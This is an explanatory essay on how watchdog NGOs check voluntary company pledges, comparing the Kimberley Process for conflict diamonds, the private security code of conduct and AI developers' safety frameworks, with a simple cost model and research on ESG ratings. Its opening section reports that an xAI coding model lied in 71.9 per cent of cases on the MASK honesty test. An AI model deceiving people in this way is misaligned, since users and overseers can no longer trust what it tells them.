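# How civil-society watchdogs hold companies to their commitments: conflict diamonds, private security and AI safety pledges

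## What is a civil-society watchdog, and which company promises does it check?

A civil-society watchdog is a non-governmental body that checks company conduct against a stated standard and publishes what it finds. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a policy under which it would not release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that follows AI developers, recorded the mismatch. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports both the mismatch and xAI's defence that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

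xAI had made a commitment, or pledge: a public promise by a company about its future conduct, which it had no legal duty to make. The Midas Project could not answer with a formal sanction, meaning a penalty that some body has the authority to impose, such as a fine, a suspension or a trade ban. It could only publish, and hope that a third-party enforcer took notice. A third-party enforcer is whoever can impose the cost that a watchdog cannot: a buyer, an investor, an employee, a state, a prosecutor or a court. California's attorney general is one. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over what he called deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. His office bases the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on state law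 against unfair competition and public nuisance. A watchdog could publish much the same accusation, but it has no standing to demand the civil penalties.

### Auditors, regulators and campaigns

A paid auditor also compares conduct with a standard, but the company, or the scheme it has joined, decides what the auditor examines and grants access. A watchdog usually has no right to see files or enter premises, so it works from what companies publish and what staff, customers or neighbours are willing to tell it. But it chooses its own questions, which matters most where a company has written the standard itself. Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, another AI developer, which published a separate and thinner safety document shortly before a California law on such documents took effect. On Gallagher's reading, Anthropic designed that document to be easy to comply with, so an auditor who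 asked whether the company had followed it would probably answer yes. A watchdog can compare it with the company's older, stricter document and report the difference.

A regulator has legal power to demand information and to punish. Gallagher contrasts AI safety with American financial reporting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting standards and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Public companies don't write the accounting rules for their own audits, whereas AI developers write their own safety rules and, for the most part, also judge whether they have kept them. Watchdogs have stepped in to check on the developers, but they have none of the agency's powers.

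A watchdog needs only to show what a company promised and what it then did, while a campaigner for new rules must persuade people that a rule would be good. The same organisations do both. Gallagher's essay first lists promises that four companies broke or bent, then calls for minimum standards that none of the four has accepted. It helps to tell the two apart, because anyone can check a reported breach against the text of the promise, whereas a demand for a better promise rests on a judgement about policy.

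Watchdogs also check some promises that an official body can enforce, though these are not commitments in the sense above. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general as a condition of its restructuring. A year later the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company on it. One clause required the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to appoint, within a year, one more director who does not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit did so about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. The graders marked this as meeting the minimum requirements "but not the intent". They could only comment on the clause's intent, although the attorney general can enforce its wording.

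### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process (KP) is a government-run scheme, in force since 2003, that certifies rough diamonds as free of conflict diamonds. Member governments promise one another to keep conflict diamonds out of the shipments that cross their borders. In December 2026 the scheme had 60 members, called participants, representing 86 countries because the European Union counts as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* explains that a conflict diamond is one that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict against legitimate governments, so abuses by a government's own forces fall outside the scheme. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service,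 describes the KP as a tripartite initiative of governments, industry and civil society, but only governments have a say in decisions. The diamond industry takes part as an observer, as does the Civil Society Coalition, a group of NGOs whose role dates from the agreement that founded the scheme.

The founding text of the Kimberley Process (KP) is weakly worded for a scheme that governs a world trade. In the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), participants "recommend" provisions, including that each "should ensure" that a certificate accompanies every shipment of rough diamonds it exports. The European Commission (2002) reported that the talks would not produce the formal agreement originally envisaged, and that participants would have to put internal legislation in place before the launch. The European Union passed a regulation for this purpose, which EUR-Lex, its legal database,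 publishes with the full scheme annexed, and other governments passed their own laws. As a result, according to a guide by the NGO IMPACT (2018), the KP is legally binding in some 80 countries, and no rough diamonds may pass between them without a government certificate.

The KP therefore applies to a diamond company through the law of the country where it trades. According to guidance from the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, an exporter must go through a government office, which verifies the source of the stones, packs them in a tamper-resistant container and issues a uniquely numbered certificate. A dealer who evades the office answers to national authorities, and the KP itself cannot fine the dealer. The scheme puts pressure on countries, because participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another and a country that loses its place can no longer trade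 them lawfully with the rest. Companies do make one promise of their own, under the voluntary self-regulation that the scheme's text provides for. Traders give warranties for their stones, independent auditors verify the warranties company by company, and the industry sets the penalties.

This means an NGO has to check a government first. IMPACT's *The Key to Kimberley* (2017) points out that a state issuing a certificate is vouching that the stones are conflict-free, as well as describing the parcel physically. The state can honestly vouch for the stones only if it has working internal controls over what enters the export chain. Certificates and sealed containers are easy to inspect at an airport, but it is much harder to check whether the controls behind them work, and much of the NGOs' monitoring has gone into this.

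### The private security code

Private security also has a document for states, but here the companies made their own promise too. In the Montreux Document of 2008, a group of governments set out the international law that already applied to states' dealings with private military and security companies during armed conflict, and listed good practices. Companies sign the International Code of Conduct (ICoC), which followed in 2010. In the current version, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), they accept a responsibility towards everyone their business affects, including clients, employees and the people who live where the guards work.

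Many of the promises are specific enough for an outsider to test. Guards may fire on a person only in self-defence or the defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. Companies must report any reasonable suspicion of crimes such as torture or human trafficking to the client and to a competent authority. They may not excuse such crimes by citing superior orders or a national emergency. They must also follow the code even when the client's contract leaves it out.

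None of this is law, and the code itself "creates no legal obligations and no legal liabilities" beyond those that companies already have. Companies do agree to write compliance into their contracts with staff and subcontractors, which gives the code some indirect legal force. Those contracts let a company discipline a guard, but they give an injured bystander no grounds to sue.

The signatories also agreed to set up an outside body to oversee them, which became the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in 2013. Its members are governments, companies and civil-society organisations, and the NGOs can vote, unlike the KP's observers. ICoCA certifies and monitors companies, and it accredits independent auditors who visit them on site, including in the field. Its formal sanctions affect a company's standing within the association. For example, a "transitional" member that is not certified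 in time loses its membership until it is, although it may qualify for a lesser, non-voting status. ICoCA cannot fine anyone or stop a company from working, and it has no power over companies that never join.

### AI safety pledges

AI companies began to make collective safety promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the White House voluntary commitments. These included testing models for dangers before release, guarding unreleased models against theft and helping users recognise AI-generated material. The United States government assigned no agency to check them. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding set at a summit in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories,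 including Amazon, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

Under the central undertakings, each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would also assess whether its models had crossed those thresholds or were close to doing so. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

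The qualifications matter nearly as much to anyone checking compliance. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. They may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty, and it asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society help judge whether the companies keep to their frameworks. It does contain one sentence useful to a watchdog, a note that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

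A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given risk thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies and has since compared them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments and twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six of the original sixteen companies had no framework among the twelve: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve frameworks defined dangerous levels of capability, and eight stated conditions for halting development. The three companies that did not define such levels may still have kept their promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.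 The lack of halting conditions in the other four frameworks is harder to excuse, because all the companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

Frameworks also change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. By October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, companies were starting to adopt another self-regulatory framework, laid out by President Donald Trump. Trackers are maintained public records of whether and how companies have acted on named pledges. They exist partly because so few people could follow all this otherwise. Some watchdogs also use these records to grade companies.

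In one respect the AI pledges have moved towards the diamond model, in which national law gives force to a text that is not legally binding by itself. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The companies still decide what goes into the framework that the law enforces. OpenAI published one in May 2026 that names four categories of danger. It sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control over a model. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes OpenAI's approach to that category as exploratory. By September the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of having released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning a tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was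 "confident" in its compliance, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the company some room, because it commits OpenAI to estimating risks by tier "where appropriate and practicable" and publishing "details" of its assessments when a model launches, without quite promising to publish the tier. But it also commits OpenAI to reviewing its risk tiers before accepting a risk, and if OpenAI did so for these models, it has not published the result.

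## How can an organisation that cannot punish change what a company does?

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing models without assigning them a risk tier, the accusation itself carried no penalty. It could matter only if a customer, an employee, an investor or California's attorney general acted on it. Leverage is the ability to change a company's conduct by making others likely to reward or punish it. Apart from persuasion, it is the only power a watchdog has over a company.

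### Routes to someone with power

The most familiar way for a watchdog to change what a company does is to influence the company's customers or investors. They have to come across the watchdog's published finding, believe it, care about it and have somewhere else to take their money. Enough of them must then leave, or look likely to leave, for managers to notice and understand why. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) point out in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* that investors don't have to share the watchdog's values. Someone indifferent to pollution may still read a poor environmental rating as a warning of clean-up bills, outdated equipment or trouble with regulators. When a rater covers more of an industry, people who want to avoid a badly rated firm also have more alternatives.

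A watchdog can instead write for one powerful reader, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a large buyer, and public attention then matters much less. Political scientists call a version of this fire-alarm oversight, a term Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used in 1984 to explain how the United States Congress supervises government agencies. Congress can run "police patrols", looking for trouble itself through hearings, studies and field visits. Or it can set up "fire alarms" by giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge an agency in court, then waiting for them to complain. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explains that legislators would prefer fire alarms because interest groups do the monitoring at their own expense, and legislators can take credit for dealing with problems their constituents already care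 about. On this view, agencies are highly accountable to Congress even when Congress seems inattentive.

Congress, however, sets up the alarms it answers. It creates the rights to information and to sue, and the agencies act on its behalf. A watchdog that checks a voluntary pledge has to set up its own alarm and can't be sure that anyone will respond. Magazinnik also cites an objection from another political scientist, Rachel Potter, that agencies can act before anyone complains and set rules that limit their own actions in ways that suit them. A company that writes its own pledge has even more freedom to do this.

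Local activists whose own government blocks them can turn to international NGOs, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press the government responsible. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this "boomerang" theory in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), and E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it. A village beside a diamond mine might take this route if its own government had a stake in the mine. The villagers would supply evidence, an NGO abroad would check and publicise it, and a country that imports the stones would apply the pressure. This approach fails if the importing country cares more about good relations with the mining country than about the complaint.

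Employees can put pressure on a company by objecting, resigning, turning down a job offer or passing documents to a watchdog. A company that depends on scarce specialists suffers when they leave. Rivals also exert pressure, usually without meaning to. Sharkey and Bromley argue that a published comparison gives firms something new to compete over and shows those doing poorly whom to copy. Over time, it can also change what managers in an industry regard as normal. Sharkey and Bromley cite research by Sauder and Espeland on American law schools, which at first condemned the rankings in *U.S. News and World Report*. Applicants found the rankings useful, so the schools turned to whatever would raise their position, even where the benefit to students was less clear.

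An NGO can also lend its reputation to a scheme or withdraw it. Governments and companies that run a scheme often want NGOs to take part because their presence reassures outsiders that the scheme is serious. An NGO that is willing to leave can therefore ask for something in return for staying, such as a stricter rule or an investigation. If it doesn't get it, it can leave publicly, as Global Witness did when it left the Kimberley Process in 2011. But an NGO can leave only once, and it then loses its access to meetings and documents. If other NGOs stay, outsiders may not notice that anything has changed.

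### Keep, break or rewrite

A simple model shows how these routes depend on one another. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company c. If the company breaks the promise, a watchdog detects the breach with probability p, an enforcer acts on the watchdog's report with probability q, and the company then loses L. On average a breach costs the company pqL, so a company that looks only at costs will keep its promise when pqL is greater than c.

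In an invented example, keeping a promise costs a company $10 million. A watchdog detects half of all breaches, an enforcer acts on one in five of its reports, and the company loses $150 million when the enforcer acts. The expected cost of a breach is 0.5 × 0.2 × $150 million = $15 million, so the company keeps its promise. If the enforcer acts on only one report in ten, the expected cost falls to $7.5 million and the company breaks its promise, even though the watchdog still detects half of all breaches.

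Because the three terms multiply, a watchdog can't always make up for a weak enforcer by catching more breaches. When q is 0.1, the company keeps its promise only if p is above two-thirds. When q is 0.05, the expected loss is only 7.5 even if the watchdog catches every breach, which is too little to stop the company from breaking its promise openly.

A company that wrote its own promise can also rewrite it. Let r be what the company loses by doing so, including embarrassment and any goodwill the old promise had earned. The company rewrites the promise whenever r is below both c and pqL. The table sets r at 8 in every row except the last, and keeps c at 10 and L at 150 throughout.

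| p | q | Cost of keeping | Expected cost of breaking | Cost of rewriting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | Break |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 13.5 | 8 | Rewrite |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 13.5 | 10.5 | Keep |

If a watchdog catches half of all breaches, the company is still willing to break its promise. If it catches 90 per cent, breaking the promise becomes too expensive. The company would then keep its promise if it had no alternative, but it can instead pay 8 and publish a weaker one. Closer monitoring stops the breach but also lowers the standard, and anyone who counted only breaches would see an improvement. The AI companies that have weakened their pledges to pause development may be an example, although they may also have had other reasons.

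A watchdog can raise r, the company's expected loss from rewriting a promise, because part of r is an expected penalty. Suppose that the company loses 3 in goodwill by rewriting, that a watchdog notices every change of text, and that an enforcer reacts with probability 0.1 and inflicts a loss of 50. Then r is 3 + 5 = 8. If the enforcer reacts with probability 0.15, r rises to 10.5 and the company does better to keep the original promise. Watchdogs therefore have a reason to archive old versions of a pledge and publicise each change, as well as report breaches. An enforcer still has to care about changes, and a prosecutor who can act against a false statement may have no case against a company that openly withdraws a promise.

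Companies also decide whether to promise anything at all. Say that a promise brings a company 9 units of benefit by improving recruitment and easing political pressure. The company will make the promise if it expects to break it and lose 7.5 units on average. It will stay silent if watchdogs and enforcers have closed off every option that would lose it less than 10 units. Stronger oversight of a voluntary scheme can therefore reduce its membership, and whether that is a loss depends on how much the broken promises were misleading people.

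In the model, managers know all these quantities and care about nothing else. In reality, some managers keep promises because they believe in them, and all of them can only guess at q. The cost of keeping a promise may also be lower than managers think. Sharkey and Bromley list ways in which firms have cut pollution at little expense. An electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing its solder-plating baths every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had shift supervisors walk round every four hours looking for leaks. Where c is close to zero or negative, a critical report may work just by drawing managers' attention to the problem.

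### Poor ratings and pollution

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on pollution, because American firms report their toxic releases to a federal inventory and anyone can compare the figures before and after a firm is rated. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used ratings from KLD Research & Analytics, which advised investors on which firms were socially responsible. When KLD expanded its coverage, it rated some firms for the first time while comparable firms remained unrated. Firms whose first rating was poor tended to cut their emissions more than either unrated firms or firms with better ratings. Chatterji and Toffel had predicted the strongest response from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply (a low c in the model) or expected to gain most from improving (a high qL).

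Sharkey and Bromley used the same ratings to test whether a firm polluted less when KLD rated more of its competitors. They followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004, in industries such as metal mining, electricity and chemicals, and compared each firm with itself in other years so that fixed features such as its location could not distort the result. When the share of competitors with a rating rose by one percentage point, the firm's toxic releases fell by about 6.6 per cent on average. At that rate, a ten-point rise would cut releases by about half, and it is hard to believe that ratings alone could have so large an effect. The fall came from firms that were themselves rated, while unrated firms showed no clear response on average.

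Then they divided the firms by industry. Poorly rated firms in heavily regulated industries cut their emissions substantially as KLD rated more of their competitors, while those in lightly regulated industries showed no significant response. Poorly rated firms also responded in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. Even unrated firms responded if their industry was heavily regulated. These results fit the idea that a rating works when somebody can act on it. But firms with middling or good ratings responded in every setting, so fear of a regulator cannot be the whole explanation.

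AI development is highly competitive, which should make a poorly graded AI company more responsive. But most of it has faced little AI-specific regulation, which should make the company less responsive. Sharkey and Bromley ran the two comparisons separately, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of the rating itself. A poorly rated firm in a regulated industry may have cleaned up because it expected the rating to attract an inspector, or because inspectors were already pressing the worst polluters. Sharkey and Bromley adjusted for falling emissions among a firm's competitors, which would account for pressure on a whole industry but not for pressure aimed at particular offenders. They did find evidence that the firms had cut emissions and not merely reported less. Even the lightly regulated firms in their sample operated under American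 environmental law, so none of this research shows what a rating does where no authority regulates the firms.

Good ratings may make companies behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, from the early 1990s, in which a favourable rating led firms to perform worse afterwards. This seems to conflict with Sharkey and Bromley's sample, where the better-rated firms also cut their emissions relative to unrated ones. The studies cover periods about a decade apart, which may explain some of the disagreement. A watchdog therefore can't assume that praise will encourage a company to do more.

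KLD also differed from a watchdog in that it sold ratings to investors who had already decided to use them, so it started with readers who would act on its findings. It rated firms on what they did, regardless of what they had promised. A watchdog that reports a broken promise may have a stronger case, because the company set the standard itself, but it often has to find its own readers.

### What investors and customers do with a rating

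Evidence on how investors respond comes from what happens to a company's shares after its ESG rating changes. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) found that funds adjusted their holdings slowly, over up to two years. Over a year, a downgrade led to a return 2.37 per cent lower than would otherwise have been expected. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a difference of about $240 million. Upgrades had a weaker effect in the other direction.

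The companies' response was much weaker. Berg and his colleagues found that rating changes had no significant effect on capital expenditure, where one would expect spending on a cleaner factory or a safer plant to show up. Companies adjusted their ESG practices after a rating change, but only in governance. Investors seem able to impose a real cost on companies without getting much improvement in what the rating is supposed to measure.

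Researchers also disagree about whether a downgrade costs a company anything on the stock market. An earlier study had reported that companies' shares underperformed by 1.2 per cent a month after a downgrade and outperformed by 0.6 per cent a month after an upgrade. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, a replication corrected errors in the study's method and found that neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The original study had assumed that investors rebalanced their portfolios every month, immediately after a rating changed, and its data didn't cover all the companies it claimed to cover. A second set of ratings showed no short-term effect either. These results are compatible with the slow response that Berg and his colleagues found, and they suggest that a watchdog should not expect the stock market to punish a company in the weeks after a bad report.

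Investors may also react to a rating without asking what lies behind it. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* examines a case in which some companies' ratings rose for purely mechanical reasons, with no change in what the companies did. ESG funds became more likely to pick those companies, though funds that already owned the shares did not buy more. The effect appeared even among actively managed funds, whose staff should have been able to spot the difference. A rater evidently has leverage here because its ratings influence where funds invest, but a mistake in its method can reward a company as effectively as an improvement in the company's conduct.

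Customers can be more demanding, particularly when they check for themselves. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held certificates under the management standards of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. All had promised to follow a standard, but how far they chose to comply depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from those customers, and their own capabilities. This is close to the calculation in the model, except that a customer that inspects a supplier and can cancel its orders supplies both p and q. A watchdog has to find a customer willing to act on its findings.

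### Better scores without better conduct

If a rating affects investors and customers, a company has a reason to work on the rating as well as on its conduct. In *Do Corporations Care about ESG Ratings?*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2023) used data from Sustainalytics, a leading ESG rater, to test how far companies do this. Sustainalytics scores each company on dozens of criteria and combines the scores using weights that it occasionally changes. When it raised a criterion's weight by one percentage point, companies' scores on that criterion rose by about 14 per cent in the same month.

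Few companies can change how they operate that fast, so Cornaggia and Cornaggia looked for outside evidence that conduct had improved. Better conduct should have led to less bad publicity and, on environmental criteria, smaller releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers found no reduction in bad publicity and little evidence that companies changed how they handled toxic chemicals over the next two years. They also considered whether Sustainalytics was choosing its criteria to flatter companies, for instance by dropping those on which companies did badly, and found no sign of it.

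The more likely explanation is that Sustainalytics sends each company a draft report and asks for comments, which gives the company a chance to argue for a better score. The jump in scores was largest on preparedness criteria, many of which a company can meet by drafting a policy on, for example, money laundering, data privacy or conflict minerals. It was also larger for companies with more ESG-minded investors and customers. In a later version of the research, *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) write that the improvements "appear cosmetic".

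Cosmetic compliance adds a fourth option to the model. Suppose that a company spends 3 on looking compliant, and that this reduces the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.2. With q at 0.1 and L at 150, the expected loss from a breach falls to 3. The total cost is then 6, which is less than keeping the promise (10) or rewriting it (8). A stronger enforcer increases the company's loss if it is detected, but this also makes every reduction in the chance of detection more valuable. This would explain why Cornaggia and Cornaggia found the effect strongest where investors and customers cared most.

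Another rater, Refinitiv, had a similar result when it began to penalise firms that neglected sustainability reporting in 2020. *Do Firms Care about ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) found that the firms whose scores fell most then raised them significantly by publishing sustainability reports, setting up committees on social responsibility and answering raters' surveys. There are signs that these firms had begun to improve before the change, so it may explain only part of the improvement. The firms whose scores rose under the new method had well-established reporting, but they also tended to have higher carbon emissions.

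Disclosure still has some value, since a watchdog can't check a promise that a company hasn't published. But AI safety pledges are especially exposed to the problem. The Seoul commitments call for a safety framework, which a company can draft far more quickly than it can change how it tests and releases models. A watchdog that gives credit for having a framework is measuring preparedness, and Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that scores on this kind of criterion were the easiest to change.

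Records of failure seem to be more informative than records of merit. KLD gave each firm a list of environmental "concerns" and a separate list of "strengths". Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared both lists with the firms' environmental records. The concerns were fairly good summaries of past performance, and firms with more of them went on to have slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. This is encouraging for watchdogs, because much of what they publish is about breaches. However, a firm that responds to a poor rating by cutting its emissions faster than others may still pollute more than they do.

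### Industry codes without penalties

Companies also promise to police themselves. The best-known test of self-policing concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association set up after a deadly accident in 1984. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but for years the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members that fell short. Its supporters could still expect it to work because members met regularly, watched one another and shared an interest in the industry's reputation.

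In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared this expectation with the critics' prediction that companies would take advantage of a code without sanctions. Their findings favoured the critics. They concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful self-regulatory body, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A company that joins such a code shares in the good reputation of the whole membership, whether or not it does what the code requires. With no outside checks and no penalty, p and q are both close to zero, so the size of L hardly matters.

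Voluntary programmes are hard to study because companies choose whether to join. When members are compared with outsiders, the programme may look worse than it is if companies with poor records are keener to join, or better than it is if the most conscientious companies join. A disappointing result for members is therefore good evidence that membership doesn't guarantee improvement, but weaker evidence about how the same companies would have behaved if they hadn't joined.

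*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that regulated organisations with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful where an organisation is already motivated to behave well, but that it cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence. Their result bears on where watchdogs should focus their effort, because a pledge from a company with a bad record is less reliable than the same pledge from a company with a good one. The study doesn't show how organisations would behave without a regulator.

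King gives NGOs a larger role in his later comments on why some codes succeed and others fail. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes discipline their members through either the coercive power of NGOs or the threat of government regulation. They also need clear and impartial evaluation, which the more successful ones often get from third parties, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules as conditions change. King says a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, the researchers had some influence on the industry by publishing evidence that its voluntary code was failing.

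## How did NGOs gain a say in policing conflict diamonds?

In December 1998, Global Witness, a small NGO in London, accused the world's largest diamond company of buying stones that paid for a civil war. Just over four years later, governments launched the Kimberley Process (KP), and Global Witness had a seat at its meetings. It won that seat by publishing evidence that officials and diamond companies found hard to ignore, with help from powerful allies that had their own reasons to act.

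### Two NGO reports and a United Nations panel

UNITA, Angola's main rebel movement, lost an election in 1992 and went back to war. Its foreign backing had dwindled with the end of the Cold War, so it relied increasingly on diamonds. In *A Rough Trade* (1998), Global Witness estimated that UNITA had controlled 60 to 70 per cent of Angola's diamond production since 1992 and earned at least $3.72 billion from it. From July 1998 the United Nations banned trade in Angolan diamonds without a government certificate of origin. Global Witness found that smugglers were still flying stones out through countries such as Zambia, and that most ended up on the open market in Antwerp, Belgium, the centre of the trade, or elsewhere.

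De Beers, which sold about 80 per cent of the world's rough diamonds, was the main corporate target. Much of the case against it came from its own annual reports, which described heavy buying of Angolan diamonds in years when UNITA held most of the mines. This was strong circumstantial evidence that De Beers had bought UNITA's diamonds, although doing so did not breach United Nations sanctions until 1998. Global Witness asked De Beers to stop supplying any dealer who handled UNITA's diamonds. It also asked the Security Council to require a certificate of origin for every diamond traded, an early version of the scheme that governments later adopted.

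Officials responded quickly to Global Witness's report. By February 1999 British diplomats had met the NGO to discuss its findings, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1999). Robert Fowler, a Canadian ambassador and the new chair of the United Nations committee on Angolan sanctions, urged governments to make sanctions-breaking a crime. *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade* (Bieri, 2009), a history that draws on more than 20 interviews with campaigners, officials and industry figures, argues that the report also set a standard for later investigators, because the United Nations could hardly uncover less than a small NGO had.

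In October 1999 De Beers announced its own embargo on Angolan diamonds, according to the trade-press article *Global Witness Is Watching* (Rapaport, 1999). Around the same time Global Witness joined one German and two Dutch organisations in Fatal Transactions, a campaign to tell consumers what their diamonds might have funded.

Partnership Africa Canada, an NGO now called IMPACT, extended the argument to Sierra Leone in January 2000. Rebels there had been fighting since 1991 and were notorious for cutting off civilians' hands and feet. They traded diamonds for weapons through neighbouring Liberia. The NGO's report *The Heart of the Matter* (2000) compared what West African countries mined or exported with what Belgium recorded importing from them.

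| Country and period | Local figure | Belgian record of imports |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1998 | 8,500 carats exported | 770,000 carats |
| Liberia, 1994–1998 | Mining capacity of 100,000 to 150,000 carats a year | More than 6 million carats a year |
| Ivory Coast, 1995–1997 | Small industry closed in the mid-1980s | More than 1.5 million carats a year |

Belgium's recorded diamond imports from Sierra Leone were about 90 times Sierra Leone's own recorded exports. Belgium listed the last country of export as the origin, so the figures could not show where each stone came from, and some "Liberian" diamonds reportedly came from as far away as Russia. But the figures did show that smuggling was taking place on a huge scale and that Belgium's paperwork could not detect it. The Diamond High Council, which checked imports for the Belgian government, was also the industry's lobby group.

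In March 2000 a Security Council panel of experts gave the campaign official backing. Its members had visited nearly 30 countries and interviewed defectors from UNITA, and they used only information that a second trusted source confirmed. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) accused the presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo of accepting diamonds from UNITA's leader. It also described controls in Antwerp as so lax that they might encourage illegal trade. Belgium had set up a diamond task force in 1999, but the panel learned that it had never met. The panel recommended a conference of experts to design controls on diamonds from the mine to the trading floor.

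### Why a boycott frightened the trade

In 1998 the world's mines produced rough diamonds worth $6.7 billion, which ended up in jewellery worth close to $50 billion. Much of what buyers pay for is the sentiment attached to a diamond, and a customer who associates the stone with mutilated children can choose another present. Customers also can't tell an Angolan diamond from a Namibian one, so a scandal about some diamonds threatens sales of all of them. Industry interviewees told Bieri that they had feared a repeat of the successful campaign against fur.

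De Beers had the most to lose because it sold most of the stones. It could not leave the problem to its competitors, and it had enough influence to get thousands of small family firms to follow it. In July 2000 the industry set up the World Diamond Council to represent it on conflict diamonds, which Bieri attributes partly to fear of an outright boycott.

The NGOs never called for a boycott. A collapse in sales would have hurt miners in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, whose diamonds did not fund wars, as well as cutters in India. Nelson Mandela warned against damaging a vital industry, and De Beers's chairman argued that a damaged market would produce more wars. Partnership Africa Canada acknowledged the danger and avoided the word "boycott", but the trade could still see that one might follow if it did nothing. The group published sample slogans for a consumer campaign, including "Diamonds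 are a guerilla's best friend", and noted that British consumers had helped to end the Atlantic slave trade by campaigning against sugar grown by slaves.

Some of the evidence for this explanation dates from the time. In November 1999 Martin Rapaport, an influential American dealer and publisher, wrote that the industry did not want a conflict with NGOs and that cooperation was in its economic interest. His statement carries more weight than interviews given five or six years later, when people on all sides had reason to describe their cooperation favourably. Bieri also compares the diamond campaign with less successful campaigns against "blood oil" and coltan, a mineral used in mobile phones. She says they achieved less partly because people can't easily give up oil or phones, though coltan also has a more complicated supply chain.

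### Sanctions and producer states

The Security Council had banned UNITA's diamonds five months before Global Witness published its report, so fear of a boycott can't fully explain how NGOs gained a say. The embargo gave Global Witness a legal standard to hold traders to and gave Fowler's committee a reason to investigate. Bieri and Boli, in *Trading Diamonds Responsibly*, credit "parallel efforts by a few NGOs and the United Nations" with making conflict diamonds a global issue.

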